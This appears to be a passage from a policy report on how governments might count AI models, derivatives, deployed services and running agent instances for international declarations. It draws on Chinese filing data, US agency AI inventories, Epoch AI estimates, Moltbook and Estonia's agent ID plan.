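Even if governments agreed on what counts as a derivative, they would still have to decide which of them should declare it. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and its weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Suppose a French company downloads the model from Hugging Face, fine-tunes it to write radiology reports and uploads the result there, and a hospital in Brazil then runs it. China could declare the radiology model as the state of the original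 developer, France as the state of the modifier, the United States as the state of the hosting platform, or Brazil as the state of the user.

In the European Commission's examples, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider, so the host does not become one. The French company would become a provider if its fine-tuning passed the one-third threshold, which is very unlikely for a radiology model. Below that threshold, the guidelines do not assign responsibility for the changes, and Orrick interprets this as leaving responsibility with the original provider, in this case Moonshot. There may be an exception if the French company sells the model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg also argue that putting a company's brand on a model should make that company the provider, but that using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" should not. If states adopted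 this rule, renaming a derivative could move it from one country's declaration to another's.

The choice can greatly change how many derivatives each state counts. Suppose State A's 5,000 derivatives were each made by a different person. Of these makers, 1,000 live in State A, 1,500 in State B and 500 in State C, which also hosts the platform. The other 2,000 have not said where they live.

| Who declares | State A | State B | State C | Nobody |
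|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the original developer | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State of the modifier | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| State of the host | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| State of the user | Unknown, up to 5,000 | Unknown, up to 5,000 | Unknown, up to 5,000 | Unknown |

Assigning derivatives to the original developer's state makes a state responsible for declaring each derivative whose parentage is known. But that state (State A) cannot control what people do with a published model, and it would have to declare models it has never seen. If the total counted towards a ceiling, State B could push State A over the limit by blending two existing versions of State A's model in thousands of different proportions and uploading the results.

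Assigning derivatives to the modifier's state puts the duty on a government that might have some influence over the maker. Many makers are anonymous, however. Longpre and colleagues sorted downloads of recently created models by the developer's country for the year to August 2025. Models from China received 17.1 per cent of downloads and models from the United States 15.8 per cent, but 33.8 per cent went to models from individuals without a known affiliation and 23.8 per cent to models from international or online groups. Nearly 58 per cent of the downloads therefore could not be clearly assigned to a country. The researchers also had to choose whether to count a download of an adapted model for its adapter or for the developer of the base model. They consider both choices valid and use each in different parts of their analysis.

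It can be hard to tell who modified a model even when everyone's location is known. A Brazilian bank might send its examples to State A's developer, which fine-tunes M for the bank on the developer's own machines and keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified the model, which would point to State A. But the bank chose the data and is the only user, so Brazil would also have a reasonable claim.

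A count by host is easy to compile, because a platform can list its files. But it would credit the United States with most of the world's open-weight models, even those made elsewhere, and the US total would fall sharply if the platform moved its legal seat abroad. A count by user comes closest to what a rival wants to know, but no government can see what its citizens have downloaded to their own computers. For open-weight models, this count would also differ little between states, since any state can get the weights.

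Governments could avoid much of this by listing each published base model once, in a shared annex that counts towards no state's total. China would report that Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and every state would then assume that the others had it. A state would declare a derivative only if its own agencies had made or commissioned it. Hacker and Holweg propose something similar for companies, with a voluntary repository of unmodified models and a second register in which modifiers record the main features of their versions. Under this approach, the small model would appear once in the annex, and State A would declare none of the 5,000 derivatives unless a ministry had commissioned some of them.

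### Distillation without permission

Even if a developer chooses not to publish a model, a competitor can copy some of its abilities by distilling it through an ordinary customer account. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month.

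DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge in material published with its *Nature* paper on the R1 model in September 2025. Its researchers wrote that they had trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. If this is right, a developer can partly distil a rival's model without intending to, and any large model trained on the recent web may be a distant derivative of several others.

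An outsider would struggle to settle such a dispute. Anthropic's logs can show what the accounts asked and how Claude answered, but only the accused companies' records can show whether they trained on the answers. The amounts are also small compared with pre-training. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.3 per cent of what State A's developer used for M. A developer would still need its own base model, which it could then improve with Claude's answers.

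That is a reason to treat a distilled model as the distiller's own. Hacker and Holweg agree that distillation generally produces a new model, particularly when a different company does it. They write that if DeepSeek did distil OpenAI's models, DeepSeek's models would clearly be new even if they behaved almost identically to OpenAI's. But they would presume that a model distilled from a very capable teacher has the teacher's abilities until someone shows otherwise. Who declares a model is then a separate question from how seriously other states should take it.

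Under the Commission's method of measuring training computation, a developer must count the computation that the teacher used to write the training text, unless that text is public, but not the computation that trained the teacher. Running a model takes about 2 × N × D FLOP, a third of what it takes to train it on the same number of tokens. If M wrote all ten trillion tokens for State A's small model, this took 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the small model's own training brings its total to about 2.05×10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If the developer had published the text beforehand, the total would be 4.8×10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold.

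A ceiling could reverse a government's interest in accusing a foreign developer of copying. Today, the US government might want the world to see a Chinese model as a copy of an American one. If derivatives counted toward the total of the original developer's state, that claim would add the Chinese model to the US total, so the US government would probably prefer to call the model an original.

### Derivatives as a unit

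Derivatives are less clearly defined than base models. Honest officials could disagree about whether to count adapters, quantised versions and small successive changes, and about which state should declare them. A compute threshold helps, but the one-third rule would probably reduce the count of State A's outside derivatives from 5,000 to zero. A lower threshold would restore some of them, but no technical finding determines where to set it.

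The number is also easy to raise. Under the assumptions in the Commission's worked examples, a single Nvidia H100 chip could fine-tune State A's small model on 100 million tokens in less than three hours. Quantising or merging models takes even less effort. A developer can also easily lower the number by deleting a public page or combining several versions under one name, although copies of the models may survive elsewhere.

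Anyone can check public derivatives to some extent by reading the platform's records and running lineage tests, but private ones are almost impossible to detect. If a ministry fine-tuned a downloaded model on a few chips over a weekend, Baker and colleagues' verification scheme would not detect it.

A few derivatives matter a lot to other states. A rival could reasonably worry more about a capable open-weight model without its safeguards, or one that an army has trained to select targets, than about another base model. But a total of 5,000 derivatives would not distinguish such a model from compressed copies and hobby projects. Other states would learn more from a declaration that named the kinds of modification that concern them, and required a short description of each, than from the total, though they could rarely confirm that the list was complete.

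## Counting deployed services

Other states worry about a model trained to select targets mainly because of what an army might do with it. A declaration could record such uses directly by listing deployments, each of which is a model that a named operator uses for a stated purpose. A hospital that uses one model both to summarise patients' notes and to answer the telephone has two deployments, however many replicas serve them.

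Governments already keep lists of deployed AI for domestic purposes. China registers AI services that companies offer to the public, and American agencies publish a yearly list of their own uses of AI. No treaty limit depends on either list, so the errors in them are probably unintentional. A limit would lead to deliberate misreporting as well.

### Filing and registering in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, keeps its register under interim rules on generative AI. A provider must enter its service in the register if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a broad test that covers most popular chatbots. This normally requires a national filing, but if an application directly calls a model already on file, through an application programming interface (API) or by other means, the regulator's local office registers it instead. A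 live application must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. State A's developer would therefore file the chatbot it runs on M, while a travel agency whose booking assistant calls M would register the assistant locally.

| Date | National filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not reported |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
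| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The October figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of filings for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives the filings for 2023 and 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and enough information to work out the 2024 registrations. The February totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and the June totals come from a Chinese business news report, Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

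These totals are cumulative. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that providers completed 124 filings in July and August. They completed another 133 in September and October. Adding both to June's 988 gives exactly 1,245. The regulator probably doesn't subtract services that close, although it's possible that none closed in those four months. If so, the total counts every service ever filed and doesn't show how many are still running. A declaration of current deployments would need a rule for removing entries.

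A count of deployed services would also need a rule for services that change. The October notice mentions only one changed entry in two months. Chinese developers released new models more often than that, so most upgrades presumably either go unrecorded or appear as new filings. Apple completed a filing in November to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a Yicai headline. An official could treat this as one amended entry or as two new ones.

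Three of the new filings in September and October were for services that run on the phone itself. Each service is one entry, although every phone that runs it needs its own copy of the weights. Counting deployments avoids the problem of counting copies, because the phone maker offers one service however many handsets it sells.

### 490 services or 1,509 models

In July 2025 Zhang Guangyao, an official at the regulator, put the number of filings at more than 490, according to Cui. The same week, a conference tally put the number of large models in China at 1,509. Both figures could be right, because a company doesn't need to file a model that it releases for researchers or uses only in its own factory, provided the model isn't used to offer a service to the public. The tally may also have counted several versions of a model that one filed service uses.

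The officials' wording makes confusion likely. Zhang called the filed services "big models". The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) also calls them models, reporting over 200 "registered large models" and, separately, 147 registered applications. A foreign ministry that took these words literally would compare a count of services with its own count of models.

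The register covers only part of the market, and a reader who relied on it alone would badly underestimate how many AI products Chinese companies offer. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products in the first phase of a clean-up campaign. At the end of June, filings and registrations together came to 1,586. The 14,000 is not a count of products missing from the register, because many of them may have broken rules unrelated to filing.

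One product can also appear on more than one list. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), another law firm's overview, describes separate filing duties for algorithms that recommend content and those that synthesise text, voices or images. If a service that uses synthesis algorithms meets the public-opinion test, both its provider and the company that supplies the technology must file. A video app with a recommendation feed, a synthetic presenter and a chatbot could therefore produce four entries in three sets of records.

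### American use cases

American agencies list AI "use cases" in their inventories. The government defines these as specific challenges or opportunities that AI may solve, so an entry can describe a plan for which no model exists yet. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies for fiscal year 2022. Twenty agencies had reported a total of 1,241 uses, and 15 of those 20 inventories had gaps or errors.

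| Entries included | Total |
|---|---|
| Everything the agencies reported | 1,241 |
| Without 277 research projects and 15 State Department entries that were not AI, if the two groups do not overlap | 949 |
| Only entries that the agencies made public | 888 |
| Only entries that the agencies described as in production | 228 |

The instructions told agencies to leave out research projects, but nine agencies included them. State Department officials said they listed theirs because they expected the projects to end up in use. Agencies gave no stage of development for 346 entries and an answer outside the permitted options for another 151. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, entered "FDA approved". Four agencies had duplicate names in their lists, and eight entries matched another in both name and summary. Agencies blamed staff mistakes and different readings of the instructions.

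The Justice Department reported four AI uses for 2022, while NASA reported 390. For 2025 the Justice Department listed 315, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Its use of AI surely grew in those three years, but the department includes the FBI and probably had more than four uses in 2022. The Small Business Administration reported none for 2022, although the news site FedScoop reports that it had deployed a machine-learning tool against loan fraud in 2021. It later showed auditors an unpublished 2024 list of 21 uses. Its first public inventory, in March 2026, listed seven, all in early development, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

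The latest government-wide inventory, published on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were in pilots or fully deployed, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 per cent, from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 per cent. Several agencies had struggled to meet the 2024 deadline, and an updated list for that year, which has 2,133 uses according to FedScoop, accounts for the lower figure. If the United States had promised another country not to more than double its uses in a year, it would have broken the promise only on the 1,757 baseline.

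It is difficult to follow a single use of AI from one year to the next. Some agencies do not give their entries unique identifiers, so Brookings' researchers had to match entries by agency and name, and they matched just over 1,000. The FBI listed its use of Amazon's image-recognition software in 2023, but the entry was missing from the Justice Department's inventory a year later. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the FBI stopped using the software, renamed the entry, merged it with another or decided to withhold it.

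### Splitting and merging

How finely an agency divides its work affects the total more than any of these errors. Pentagon staff use AI to draft reports for Congress, and the law required about 1,400 such reports in 2020 (Fortune, 2026). An official could count this as one use, as one use for each office that writes the reports, or in principle as 1,400 uses.

The White House budget office, OMB, tried to limit this in its instructions for 2025. Agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form and list their other uses individually, under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). An agency that buys a chatbot for all its staff therefore does not have to describe everything they do with it. The Department of Energy publishes its consolidated list as a separate spreadsheet with estimated numbers of licences (*DOE AI Use Case Inventory*).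 This is sensible, but the department now counts some of its AI in licences and the rest in individual uses, and the two counts cannot be added together.

A declaration could instead list only important uses, which would remove most trivial entries. American agencies already mark such uses, and which ones they mark depends heavily on the wording of the definition. In 2024 they marked AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. For 2025 the government narrowed this to AI that forms "the principal basis" for them. According to Brookings, 32 uses lost their mark, including nine in Justice Department law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Under the narrower wording, a use could come off the list if a human signs off on each recommendation, even if that human nearly always agrees.

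### The Pentagon's 685 accounts

The Defense Department's own inventory, which its AI office gave Congress in April 2021, listed 685 "project and line item accounts" that included work on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). These are budget entries. One account can pay for several uses, or for research that nobody ever puts to use, and most of the 685 paid for research. The Army had about 232 projects, 23 of which had reached procurement, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022).

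The inventory left out all classified work and everything funded from the operations and maintenance budget, and the department could not estimate how many activities that excluded. Its AI office found AI hard to track because it is usually built into another system. GAO surveyed 39 defence organisations and found no consistent definition of AI among them. Budget rules also exempted organisations from separately reporting AI investments inside weapon systems, so a missile that recognises its own target could be missing from the records used to compile the inventory.

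The department has since adopted common terms for AI and given OMB a plan for completing the inventory, and GAO has closed its recommendations on both. Better definitions help with the entries the department is willing to list, but not with classified ones.

### A thousand services on one model

Suppose that in State A, the developer of M runs two public services on it, a chatbot and a search assistant, and 998 other companies each offer one service that calls M through an API. All 1,000 services meet the Chinese test for filing or registration. Civilian ministries use M for 40 purposes and the army uses it for ten. The developer also keeps one of its three versions of M for its own engineers, who use it to write code.

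| Rule | State A's total |
|---|---|
| China's national filings | 2 |
| China's filings and local registrations | 1,000 |
| An American-style inventory of civilian government uses | 40 |
| Every use by every operator | 1,051 |

A rival that saw only the figure of 1,051 could think State A has hundreds of capable models, when it has one. If the developer changed M, all 1,051 deployments would behave differently, but the total would stay the same. China's rule that applications must display the name of their model is a partial remedy. If each entry in a declaration named its model, readers could group the entries by model and see how many depend on M.

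Some of the 998 companies could be abroad. A deployment belongs to its operator, so an airline in State B that uses M to answer customers would appear in State B's declaration, even though the developer in State A could cut off the airline's access to M within minutes. Naming the model would also show this dependence.

Services that switch between models are harder to fit into the definition. Suppose the chatbot sends easy questions to the small distilled model and difficult ones to M. A strict reading gives two deployments, because two models serve the same use, but most users would say there is one chatbot. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service for its staff, began with a version of Google's Gemini, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. If the Pentagon put a second company's model behind the same login page, a count of services would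 not change.

Negotiators could count each service once and require its operator to list every model the service may call. They would then have to decide when adding a model to the list requires a new report. Services that switch models automatically would generate many notices if every change had to be reported, but with no reporting requirement an operator could replace a weak model with a very strong one without telling anyone. A sensible rule would probably require notice only when a service starts to use a base model that has not appeared in any declaration.

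### Models that never leave the company

Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they have released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Such internal models may be the most capable in either country. China's register would not list them because it covers services for the public, and the American inventory would list them only if a government agency used them.

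The broader definition includes models that developers use internally. State A's developer is an operator and writing code is a use, so the version of M that it keeps for its engineers counts as one of the 1,051 deployments. This deployment could matter more to a rival than the 1,000 public services, because engineers with a strong model may be able to build the next one faster.

Negotiators would still have to separate use from testing. A developer tests a new model for weeks, and an engineer who asks it to repair a real program during that time is also using it. If any useful output counts as a deployment, a developer would have to report each model almost as soon as it finished training. Counting only an official decision to adopt the model would let the developer avoid reporting it by postponing that decision indefinitely. A fixed period, such as 30 days of regular work, would be arbitrary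 but easier to apply. Outsiders would have trouble checking it because the evidence is in the company's internal logs. They would probably learn of the model sooner from a declaration of training runs.

### Military uses

The civilian agencies that compiled the 2022 inventories did not disclose 353 of their 1,241 uses (28 per cent), including some for which they had left the question blank. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory is also incomplete, because the department withheld information under laws and policies that restrict sharing. A defence ministry would withhold far more, and for better reasons. It would have to describe each use to show that it was distinct, and a rival that knew which radar data an air force analyses with AI would know which data to falsify. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between monitoring and exposure.

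A ministry could declare only the number of AI uses it has deployed. This seems tolerable, since Congress's auditors published a count of 685 Pentagon AI accounts and explained why it was incomplete. But a rival could not check the number, and the ministry could, without lying, count ten targeting programmes as one use called "image analysis".

Commercial models also make it harder to assign military uses to an operator. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The operator could be the department, which gave the orders, or Palantir, which supplied the software. If Palantir declared this use under a general heading such as "data analysis for government", the entry would not show that it involved a military operation.

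States may find it easier to say what they do not use AI for than to list the services they have deployed. The understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons comes close to this, and it required neither side to list anything. Such a statement reveals less than a list but is no easier to verify.

### Deployments against the four tests

Deployments are hard to count consistently. Two officials will agree about a hospital with two distinct uses, but they can easily disagree about where one use ends and another begins. American agencies with written instructions still produced inventories that auditors could not reconcile. A treaty could reduce this disagreement by listing a few specific uses, such as controlling a power grid or selecting targets, because officials would then only have to identify which operators use AI for each one.

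The total is also easy to change by splitting or merging entries, even if the services stay the same. Withdrawing a popular service is harder because customers would notice, so a state would have more trouble faking the absence of a public service than that of a stored file. New entries are also frequent. China added 357 filings and registrations in September and October 2026, about six a day, whereas Epoch AI's median projection for very large base models is one or two a week worldwide at the end of the decade.

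Public services are easier to check than anything else in State A's inventory. A diplomat can download an app, look for its registration number and compare it with the declaration. This does not work for internal company models, let alone for the military uses that other states would most like to know about.

The best reason to declare deployments is that they show more about what a state does with AI than base models or files do. But a total gives every deployment the same weight. According to ChatAI, GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, yet it would have counted as one deployment on both dates. Operators could add the number of users to each entry, but this would understate the use of a service that mainly supplies other programs, because it may do a great deal of work with very few human users.

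## Counting running instances

Instead of counting users, an operator could count running AIs, which seem like a natural unit because they are doing work, unlike stored files. People usually call one running AI an instance, but engineers, companies and officials use the word for at least four different things, and within one country the largest of the four totals can be tens of thousands of times the smallest.

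### A shopkeeper's agent

| Meaning of "instance" | What it is | In State A |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | A loaded, working copy of a model on a set of chips | 500 |
| Session | One ongoing conversation or agent task | 100,000 at a busy moment |
| Persistent agent | An AI assistant or worker that keeps its memory from one session to the next | 2 million |
| Account | A registration under which a person or program uses a service | 20 million |

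The last two figures are new assumptions about State A. Suppose one of its account holders is a shopkeeper with an agent that checks the stock every hour. The agent opens a session, reads the notes it saved an hour earlier, orders what is missing, saves new notes and stops. Over a day the shopkeeper has one account and one persistent agent but 24 sessions, possibly on 24 different replicas. At a randomly chosen moment, the agent probably has no session open.

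Philosophers have asked which of these a person is talking to. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists the candidates that David Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance spread over several machines, and a "thread" that links the successive pieces of hardware behind one conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers rejects the abstract model and the hardware, and argues for a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory. A replica is a poor candidate because two messages in one conversation can go to different replicas, and each replica answers other people at the same time.

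Chalmers's answer is closest to counting sessions, but it leaves open whether the shopkeeper has one such entity or 24. There is one if saved notes are enough to continue a thread, and 24 if they aren't. Congdon finds the question of where the entity is located reasonably interesting but thinks it leads to a dead end. An official filling in a declaration still has to choose between counting replicas and counting sessions, because the choice changes State A's total by a factor of 200.

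### Numbering conversations

To make AI systems accountable, researchers have proposed giving each instance an identifier, like an aircraft's tail number. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define an instance as a context window (the text the model takes as input) together with the user who started it, which for most purposes is a chat session. They chose this level because two sessions of one model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. User accounts are too coarse because they separate different users' activity but not one user's sessions.

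Some consequences of this definition matter little for accountability but greatly affect the total. Regenerating a chatbot's reply creates a new instance, so a user who regenerates one answer five times has six instances. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a saved conversation keep its old identifier when a user reopens it. But if the user pastes the same text into a new chat, that chat gets a new identifier, and the company may not notice that the two are connected. A user can also combine two hosted instances into a third system on a private computer, and neither host would detect it.

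Identifiers would in principle make it possible to count running instances, but the count could be wrong because an attacker might reuse one identifier for many instances. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent identifiers to the process numbers that an operating system uses to monitor and restrict programs, and also warns that agent identifiers could be stolen. An operating system assigns every process number itself, but no single body runs all the world's AI, and people who run a model on their own machines have no company to issue an identifier. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that such schemes were still at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

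### How one replica serves many sessions

A model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chips must move the weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which takes about as long for one conversation as for a hundred. Operators therefore process requests in batches, and each pass generates one token for every conversation in the batch.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates how long Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, would take to answer users on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At 4 bits per weight, the chips read 500 gigabytes on each pass. In the simplified version of the calculation, reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds over a 1,000-token answer, and reading the stored text of each user's conversation adds half a millisecond. A single user would get the answer in 868.5 milliseconds, while a hundred users at the same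 time would each wait 918 milliseconds, less than 6 per cent longer.

The gain runs out when the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. With requests of 8,000 tokens, this happens at about 870 simultaneous users per rack, and with requests of 25,000 tokens at about 130. Beyond that point the rack's total output stops growing, so each additional user slows down the others. The number of sessions is then

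sessions = total output speed / output speed per session

State A's 500 replicas each produce 10,000 tokens a second, or 5 million in total. If each session gets 50 tokens a second, State A has 100,000 sessions. If the operator slows each session to 25 tokens a second, State A has 200,000 sessions with the same chips and weights. At five tokens a second, roughly reading speed, it would have a million, if the chips had enough memory for that many. If the replicas were not yet full, slowing each session would raise the number even more, because larger batches would also increase the total output.

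The formula covers only sessions that are producing text. Many open sessions are waiting while a person reads or a program runs a test. If nine in ten open sessions are waiting, State A has 100,000 active sessions but a million open ones.

Replicas are only slightly easier to count. Some operators use one group of chips to process requests and another to generate answers, and each group holds its own copy of the weights. According to Epoch AI, most large providers probably also load a small "draft" model that predicts the next few tokens for the large model to check. An official could count the two copies and the draft model as one, two or three replicas, so State A's 500 replicas could become 1,500.

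A count of sessions is meaningful only if states first agree on a speed. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many sessions hardware can run at a set speed. The company replays recorded work by coding agents, with up to 200 turns per session, and doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the system becomes too slow. It then narrows down the largest number the system can sustain. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it repeats the test at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, with a limit on how long an agent may wait for its first token. States could agree on one such speed and declare how many "standard sessions" their hardware can sustain. As with the warheads attributed to missiles under START I, the declared number would not describe what was actually running.

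### Day and night

Suppose State A's developer runs 500 replicas from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and 200 at night, when it uses the spare chips for training. State B runs 350 around the clock.

| Measure | State A | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas at 3 p.m. | 500 | 350 |
| Replicas at 3 a.m. | 200 | 350 |
| Average over the day | 350 | 350 |
| Replica-hours per day | 8,400 | 8,400 |

State A has the higher count in the afternoon, the lower count at night and an equal count on average. If a treaty set one moment for all parties to count their running instances, it would be midday in some countries and night in others. Any party that knew the moment in advance could also shut down replicas for an hour to lower its count.

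Peak use shows roughly what a state can run when it wants to, which matters most to a rival worried about a crisis. But the peak also depends on pricing and quotas. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times. Such policies can lower a country's peak without changing the amount of work done. Average use better measures that amount, but calculating it requires continuous records, while the peak requires records from only the busiest hour.

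Officials can add up instance-hours across sites and months. This measure works for replicas but not for sessions, because a task that takes 90,000 tokens lasts half an hour at 50 tokens a second and an hour at 25. The slower service would have twice as many session-hours for the same work. Counting tokens avoids this problem, because State A's replicas produce about 302 billion tokens a day at either speed if they are fully occupied. But a token from the small distilled model would count the same as one from M, although it takes far less computation to produce and is probably worth less to the user.

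### How many agents the chips could run

Nobody has a worldwide count of sessions, because the logs belong to the operators. Researchers instead estimate how many sessions the world's chips could support. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Computing capacity, measured as arithmetic at 8-bit precision, grew 2.6-fold. By these figures, each unit of computing power could support nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

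Li combined data on chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models. The index, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Including memory makes sense given how batching works, since a chip that moves weights faster can generate more tokens even if its arithmetic is no faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the index was built for the same reason, because chips can improve at running models by much more than their raw computing speed suggests.

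The estimate is of capacity, so it does not show how many agents anyone ran. Because it starts from sales, it probably includes chips that buyers had not yet switched on. It also depends on what work the agents are assumed to do. Epoch AI earlier put the growth at 3.4-fold a year, for a fixed model and fixed request lengths. It also calculated that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second in total, depending on the length of the requests. At 50 tokens a second per session, that is between 10 million and 400 million sessions.

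The choice of model matters about as much. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session. They projected how many chips manufacturers could make from the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, and multiplied this by the number of agents per chip. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. This equals about 33 million to 167 million agents, assuming that an employee works 40 hours a week and an agent works all 168. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware would support about 1.9 billion agents. A government could therefore multiply its declared instances by ten or more by switching to a cheaper model, but it might get less useful work out of them.

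### Moltbook's 1.6 million agents

Accounts are the easiest of the four to count, because the service already has a list of them. But the total can mean little, as it did on Moltbook, a social network that Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while humans watched. By 1 February the site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at the security company Wiz, said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. If the site's total included them, that agent had created about a third of the accounts.

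Wiz also found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. On 6 February, Fortune (2026) reported that the site had more than 1.6 million registered agents, but that Wiz had found only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 94 accounts. An earlier Fortune (2026) article reported that the database exposed more than 35,000 email addresses, which matches neither figure. It also quoted Nagli's finding that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

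Very few sessions may have been running behind these accounts at any one time. If each of the 1.6 million accounts had been active for one minute a day, the average would have been about 1,100 simultaneous sessions, which six of State A's replicas could handle. Moltbook was a new site with poor security. A government register that checked identities would exclude most invented accounts, but it would still count registrations, and a registered agent may run all day or never.

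### Agents that start other agents

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a large program. The agent starts ten other agents, one for each component, and each of these starts ten more to run tests. One request has produced 111 sessions, most of which may end within minutes. Such branching is common enough that SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* preserves the branches in its published records. That paper describes a hardware benchmark based on real sessions of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

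An official could count only the sessions that a person started, which would give one. That count is steadier, but it leaves out most of the work and misses any agent that runs on a timer. If the official counted all 111, an operator could lower its total by having one agent do the same jobs in sequence.

Chan and colleagues propose linking each new instance's identifier to that of the instance that created it. In their example, a user directs an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents, possibly through different companies. Investigators could follow the links back to the original agent and the user. The same links would let an official group the 111 sessions into one family, but they would not determine which country declares the sub-agents if some run abroad. The simplest rule would assign each session to the country where the chips are, because the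 operator there at least has the logs.

### Registers of agents

Estonia has gone furthest towards registering agents, though for domestic reasons. In June 2026 its government said it would be the first to give AI agents personal ID numbers, so that people would not have to hand over their whole digital identity to a program (Stan 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). In *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, the economy minister, Liina Vahtras (2026), presented registration as a way to close a gap in accountability.

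According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the first version of Estonia's plan would have let both individuals and companies register agents, and each person could have registered several. The October version let only individuals register, with one agent each. Experts warned that even this could create security risks and might not achieve its goals. Teige (2026) reported in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would use an "agent code" to link a person to the software acting for them.

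With one code per person, the Estonian register could never contain more agents than there are eligible people. Its total would resemble Moltbook's count of 17,000 owners more than Moltbook's count of 1.6 million accounts. That suits the register's purpose, since an online shop mainly wants to know on whose behalf an agent is buying. If Estonia declared the total to other states, however, it would be reporting the number of people who use agents.

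Other governments are at an earlier stage. In June 2026 China published its first national standard for connecting AI agents, which provides for digital identities (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). In August the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government did not yet have a unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*). Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed the problem in several groups at their meeting in San Francisco. Afterwards Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, was still asking why anyone wants to identify agents. An identifier could establish an agent's permissions, owner or liability, and each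 purpose might need a different definition of what counts as one agent.

### Limiting the hardware instead

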